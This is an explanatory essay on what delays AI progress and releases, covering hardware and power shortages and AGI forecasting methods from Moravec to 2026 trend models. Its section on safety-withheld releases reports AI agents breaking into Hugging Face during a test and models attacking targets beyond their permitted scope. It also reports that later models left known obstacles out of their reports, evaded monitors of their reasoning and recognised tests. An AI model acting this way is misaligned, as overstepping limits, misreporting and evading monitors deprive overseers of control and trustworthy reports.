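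In October 2025 the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. Micron, its American competitor, told investors in December that it could supply only half to two-thirds of what some important customers wanted. New memory factories take years to build.

Power is short for similar reasons. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company's biggest problem had shifted from a lack of chips to a lack of powered buildings to plug them into. Chips can arrive within months of being ordered, but a large new grid connection often takes several years. The latest-date model fits a single data centre well, since the grid connection usually sets the opening date. Some companies have avoided the wait by burning gas on site, as Elon Musk's xAI did in Memphis, but this costs more and annoys the neighbours.

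These shortages raise prices and limit how much people can use a model, but they seem to have had less effect on release dates. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of 3 September 2026, said the company's new flagship model would reach all paying ChatGPT customers within days. Worries about safety had delayed the model more than the shortages had.

### Releases withheld for safety

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity under its own rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release to add safety tests and kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers.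 According to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI phased the release to let businesses fix weaknesses first.

In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and delayed a larger run until 28 August. It also built a test of whether a model given an impossible task will attack something outside the permitted target. The previous model did so in 48 per cent of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none.

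That result did not carry over to the next model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, Sol, on 17 November instead. Depending on the planned date in October, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new model.

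It is hard to tell how far OpenAI had solved the problem by then. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the models. According to the quoted passages, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had apparently brought the new models back to about the standard of an earlier release without fully solving the problem.

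OpenAI would presumably have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October if it had known how to make the model stay within its limits, so the delay could be called a case of missing understanding. The cyber restrictions also depend on a missing complement, because other companies need time to repair their software, and improving Astra would not install those repairs. Faster chips would not have shortened the delay or the time needed for repairs.

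But this leaves out the decision to release a product. Let V be what customers would pay, C the cost of serving them and H the expected harm to everyone else. A company that ignores harm to outsiders releases a product once V is greater than C, while one that takes it into account waits until V is greater than C + H. Some customers would pay for Astra's full cyber abilities, so for them the product is finished, and only H keeps it off the market. Whether this third kind of delay happens depends on how much risk the developer or a regulator accepts, and its length depends on what people understand about safety.

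In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indefinitely postponed the company's open-weight model for more safety tests. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes his reason, that once the weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back". DeepSeek and Meta had already published the weights of powerful models, which they couldn't recall either. They had the same understanding as OpenAI but applied a different standard for release. OpenAI published its model that August.

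A cautious standard can also be wrong. In 2019 OpenAI took nine months to release the full version of GPT-2, partly because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, and reported at the end that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay cost OpenAI little money because GPT-2 had little commercial value.

The delays of 2026 lasted weeks, while driverless cars needed years of testing. Developers can retrain a model and run thousands of simulated tasks in a few days, but Waymo had to collect much of its evidence by driving in real time. Waymo's evidence is easier to trust, however, because it tests its cars on the same streets where it operates commercially. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, even a very large number of tests can't establish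 how often it will fail for a customer.

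## What each answer implies for forecasting

Dickmanns could predict roughly when a car would carry enough computing power to handle colour and texture, because the price of computing had been falling steadily for decades. He had no similar trend for predicting when somebody would find a good way to recognise pedestrians.

Forecasters who think missing parts delay a technique can extend a price curve to estimate when it will become affordable. Those who think missing understanding delays it can only estimate the chance of a discovery in any one year, based on how often researchers made comparable discoveries in the past.

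### How the two methods spread their bets

The job in the earlier example costs 1,000 times too much, and cheaper hardware alone would make it affordable in about 20 years. Nobody knows exactly how fast hardware prices will fall, so the date here follows a bell curve centred on year 20, with a standard deviation of three years. If the job instead needs a discovery that has a 3.4 per cent chance of being made each year, the odds are also even by year 20. The last column assumes that the job needs both cheaper hardware and the discovery, and that the two are independent.

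| Years from now | Cheaper computing has arrived | Discovery has arrived | Both have arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 29% | Under 0.1% |
| 15 | 5% | 41% | 2% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 25 | 95% | 58% | 55% |
| 40 | Almost 100% | 75% | 75% |

If nothing has happened by year 25, anyone who relied on the price curve has probably misjudged either the curve or what the job needs. Someone waiting for a discovery can still forecast a 50 per cent chance of one within the next 20 years, although a long wait is a reason to suspect that the yearly chance was lower than 3.4 per cent.

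The computer scientist John McCarthy thought in the 1970s that computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that theory was missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), his student Hans Moravec, later a roboticist, recalls McCarthy's joke that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. If that meant five breakthroughs, one after another, and each took eight years on average, the wait would average 40 years, with an 80 per cent chance of falling between 19 and 64. The eight-year figure is invented, and a real one would depend on which past discoveries one counted, the same question on which Hindsight and TRACES differed.

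### Moravec's dates

Moravec disagreed with McCarthy and tried to calculate how much computing a brain does. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, which makes about ten million detections of edges and motion a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec expected home computers to reach this speed before 2030.

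He had made similar forecasts since 1974, and his 2004 note lists how they changed.

| Forecast made | Operations a second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
| Late 1970s | About the same | A supercomputer | About 20 years later |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
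| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, but his assumption about who would pay for the machine changed his forecast dates more. If prices halve every two years, a $10 million machine takes 27 years to fall to $1,000. Moravec thought it made no sense to tie up a $20 million supercomputer imitating one person when people were plentiful. But he also pointed out that every customer can have a copy of a trained program, which is why companies now spend far more than $20 million training a single model.

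Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. In 2022 Nvidia released a $1,600 graphics card that could do about 83 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second, but humanlike robots did not arrive with it. Moravec had expected robots to be trained on factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as their own. A machine of that size could have trained GPT-3 in about five weeks, but GPT-4 would have taken some six years, according to outside estimates of the computing OpenAI used.

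Moravec supported his brain estimate with chess. Deep Blue did the equivalent of three trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Hippke's later experiment undermines this check. Hippke estimated that a 2016 program could play at Kasparov's level with about 44,000 times fewer instructions a second, so the computing needed for chess in 1997 depended on what programmers knew at the time.

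Moravec also offered an explanation for the pattern Sandberg noticed, that AI improved little while computers became vastly faster. General computing power grew about 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, but AI researchers lost access to the largest machines and kept working at about a million instructions a second. Programs began to read text and recognise speech in the 1990s, once researchers had faster computers.

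The economist Robin Hanson doubted this reading in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that many AI researchers avoided chess, speech and handwriting because those fields seemed limited by computing, and chose problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. Progress that follows hardware in such fields is therefore weak evidence about the problems those researchers chose. Moravec replied that his colleagues had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy conscious reasoning alone, and that unconscious skills need enormous amounts of both computing and knowledge. Language models have since acquired much of that knowledge from text, using a great deal of computing, so he was largely right on this point.

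The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. In a 2001 forecast quoted in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he calculated that a brain does 20,000 trillion operations a second and that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. Per dollar, the Nvidia card of 2022 was nearly 400 times too slow, or about 50 times counting its fastest low-precision arithmetic. His hardware date was too early, but chatbots could still hold a fluent conversation by 2023 because they ran on shared machines in data centres.

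### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a much more detailed forecast in 2020 for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, she gave it a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

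She asked how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. She made several estimates based on comparisons with biology, including the human brain and the whole of evolution, and took a weighted average. She then estimated how fast that requirement would fall as methods improved, and how soon changes in prices and budgets would let developers afford it.

Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He relies on John Crox's comparison of Cotra's figures, and those of a later model by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson both came close on spending and chip prices. But they expected better methods to increase what a given amount of computing could achieve by about 30 per cent a year, and Epoch AI's estimate is 200 per cent. Counting both additional computing and better methods, effective computing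 grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

A trillionfold increase takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. A thousandfold error in the estimate for the brain would move the date by only three to five years, so the growth rate matters more than the biology that attracted most of the ridicule. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people, moved to 2030.

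Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computing needed to match Krizhevsky's 2012 network halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal. Even the original 16 months, equivalent to progress of 68 per cent a year, would have given too low an estimate. As Erdil and Besiroglu had objected, an easy target makes progress in methods look slow.

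The forecast therefore went wrong where it had to predict insight. The correction is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's figure of 200 per cent includes better data and gains that depend on scale. The growth rates have been tested since 2020, but the date has not, and Alexander's judgement that the median is about twenty years late assumes that AGI is coming soon.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

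Yudkowsky thinks no estimate of this kind can work. He says the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a trend curve. The brain shows how much computing evolution needed, but evolution's methods were unlike ours. He compares estimating AGI's arrival from the brain's computing to predicting that it will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power a brain uses.

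Yudkowsky also applied Cotra's assumptions to the past. If methods double in efficiency every two or three years, a developer using only pre-transformer techniques should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the computing power. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolated curves suggest that the developer would have needed hundreds of times as much at that scale, which supports Yudkowsky on this point.

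Another of his arguments is "Platt's law", the writer Charles Platt's generalisation that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years out. But the forecasts Yudkowsky discusses fit the law loosely. Moravec's 1988 book gave a date of about 2010, which was 22 years away, and in 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. A predicted date can also reasonably keep receding, since somebody who gives a single discovery a 2.3 per cent chance each year should put the median thirty years away every year until it happens. The pattern counts more against forecasts based on price curves, because their dates should get closer as time passes.

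Moravec expected supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations a second by 2010. Yudkowsky says they reached it in 2008 and credits Moravec with nearly getting the hardware right. But Moravec wrote in a 2004 note that several supercomputers had already passed that speed. If he was right, the hardware arrived years early, and human-level AI did not arrive with it.

Defenders of Cotra's report answered that it estimates when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable. A cheaper route would only bring the date forward, so her median is better read as a loose upper limit. This defense is reasonable only if the expensive route works, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving around the level of GPT-4. Later models have gone well beyond that level, but developers also trained them to reason, so his exact claim remains untested.

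Alexander thinks progress since 2020 has mostly come from larger data centres and measurable efficiency gains, without the change of approach that Yudkowsky expected. Some readers count reasoning models as such a change. Alexander also credits Yudkowsky with a broader argument, which people can accept without being able to name a year. Yudkowsky argued that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers would look for something better.

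### When a price curve is enough

Branwen's *Timing Technology* makes a similar point about technology in general. Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab described something close to the networked life of the 1990s and 2000s. Few of the people in it became rich from those ideas, because they started a few years too early or too late. Branwen blames bottlenecks, since nobody could predict when they would clear. He quotes an industry watcher who said, "We can draw lines on a graph but we don't know the constraints." The watcher had expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was disappointed repeatedly until they suddenly did.

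Extrapolating a trend has sometimes predicted dates well. In 1990 Kurzweil extended the trend in chess programs' ratings and predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 2000, which happened in 1997. Chess suited this method because ratings measured the ability that had to improve, the champion's rating was known, and winning a match did not depend on customers.

Genome sequencing is a less clear case. In 2004 the US National Human Genome Research Institute set a goal of sequencing a person's genome for $1,000 within ten years. Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, announced in January 2014 that its new system could do it. The price fell to the target on time, but only because engineers invented new sequencing methods, and most patients still do not have their genomes sequenced. Anyone who used the price to predict routine medical use would have been badly wrong.

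A date's usefulness also depends on who needs it. An error of three years can bankrupt a start-up, as Branwen's examples show, but a government deciding whether to train more electricians for data centres could tolerate it. His argument is strongest for founders, who have to commit everything to one date, and weaker for large companies that can try again.

### What AI researchers say

In a 2016 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked some people who publish at leading AI conferences how much less AI capabilities would have progressed over the previous decade with less of one input. Separate questions covered having 500 researchers instead of 1,000, a 5-fold fall in the cost of computing hardware instead of the 20-fold fall that had occurred, half the funding, half the effort put into training datasets, and half the progress in algorithms.

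The survey published in January 2024 had 2,778 respondents, some of whom answered these questions. On average, they thought that all five inputs had contributed substantially. This fits the view that no single input explains the history, but the answers can't be turned into shares. A respondent could correctly say 40 per cent for each of the five, for a total of 200 per cent, because fewer researchers or slower computers would also have meant less progress in algorithms.

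The comparison is also uneven, because the hardware question removes a factor of four in computing per dollar, while the question about researchers removes a factor of two. Answers to such questions also change a lot with the wording. Respondents to the same survey gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116.

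### When computing can buy insight

The two methods of forecasting start to merge once AI systems can do research. A company can then make more attempts at a discovery by buying more computing power, so the yearly chance of an insight starts to depend on the price of computing power.

Moravec and Hanson argued about an early version of this in 1998. Moravec imagined 1,000 researchers, each with an ordinary workstation, who reach human-level AI in year 20, when their machines become fast enough. If their employer dismissed seven-eighths of them and spent the money on computers, the rest could have fast enough machines in year 17. Keeping only ten researchers would bring that forward to year 14. But he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in time, because discoveries take many attempts and some luck.

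Hanson replied that the model lacked a formula for how many successful attempts a given mix of researchers and machines would produce. He added that if large teams were as efficient as small ones, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Nobody can hire a million competent researchers in a day, but a company with an AI that was good enough at research could come much closer by running more copies of it.

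The copies would still need chips to test their ideas, and economists and AI researchers disagree about how much this would slow them. Forethought's formula shows why the answer matters, for example if AI makes research labour 100 times as plentiful while the computing for experiments stays the same.

| How easily labour replaces computing | Value of ρ | Growth in research output |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly easily | 0.6 | 35-fold |
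| With difficulty | −0.2 | 6-fold |
| Not at all | Towards minus infinity | None |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from data on four AI companies. Their main calculation corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. When they assumed that experiments must grow with the largest models, they found almost no substitution. The same data therefore fit both the top and the bottom row of the table, depending on that assumption.

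The history of neural networks suggests that the answer varies with the discovery. A million AI researchers might have found the better starting weights almost at once, but they could not have established the scaling laws without the large training runs. Scarce computing would go further if researchers were better at judging which experiments are worth running. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at making such judgments, though on tasks whose answers could be checked, unlike those of much research.

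### Forecasts from trends in 2026

Recent forecasts often extrapolate a measure of what AI systems can do, without addressing whether techniques arrive late for lack of parts or lack of understanding. One such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured in hours of skilled human work. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Redwood Research (2025) assumed that the horizon would double every 170 days and calculated that models would do month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability in about four years. The UK AI Security Institute has since estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months at the same reliability, which would cut the four years to three.

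The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update tries to predict when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It uses time horizons, coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes programmers), and the leading developer's annual revenue. That revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities.

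The simplest version uses uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies programmers' speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that uplift is 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, to about May 2028.

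Much of the uncertainty is about the current uplift. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR experiment measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.04 would make the wait 44 months. Even if the growth rate were known exactly, these estimates would leave the date uncertain by about two and a half years.

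Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo is a little more confident as a result. The agreement is only weak evidence, because the same three people chose the parameters for each method. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and one of them, Eli Lifland, had seen the simple model's results before he settled on his uplift estimates.

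Their dates have also moved a good deal. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group compared events with *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario, and put progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 it put progress at 70 to 90 per cent. If progress continued at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

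Extending a trend in results works only while the inputs behind it keep growing. Lifland expects data shortages to lengthen the wait somewhat, and Redwood Research expected growth in computing to slow towards the end of its four years. But AI that speeds up research could steepen the trend. The August model now also accounts for a better training method helping only once a company has trained a new model with it, which makes a very sudden acceleration less likely. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent.

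### From capability to deployment

These forecasts describe what AI could do if developers went as fast as the technology allowed, an assumption the AI Futures Project now states openly. They leave out safety pauses, like those at OpenAI in 2026, and the slow changes that customers have to make.

Alexander's *My AI Opinions* gives a rough estimate of how long those changes would take. He says personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, and he guesses ten years for AI because it has spread faster so far. With a capability date of 2028, that would put use in most jobs at 2038. But the ten years should start when AI becomes invaluable in a given job, and an Automated Coder might still be of little use to a nurse. Like Aschenbrenner, Alexander thinks AI could shorten the gap by managing its own adoption, though some changes would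 still need somebody's consent.

The revenue method works in the opposite direction, inferring capability from deployment. If customers adopt AI slowly, revenue will understate what the models can do. If companies find more uses for models they already have, revenue will rise even though the models haven't improved, and a forecaster who mistakes the rise for technical progress will expect the Automated Coder too soon.
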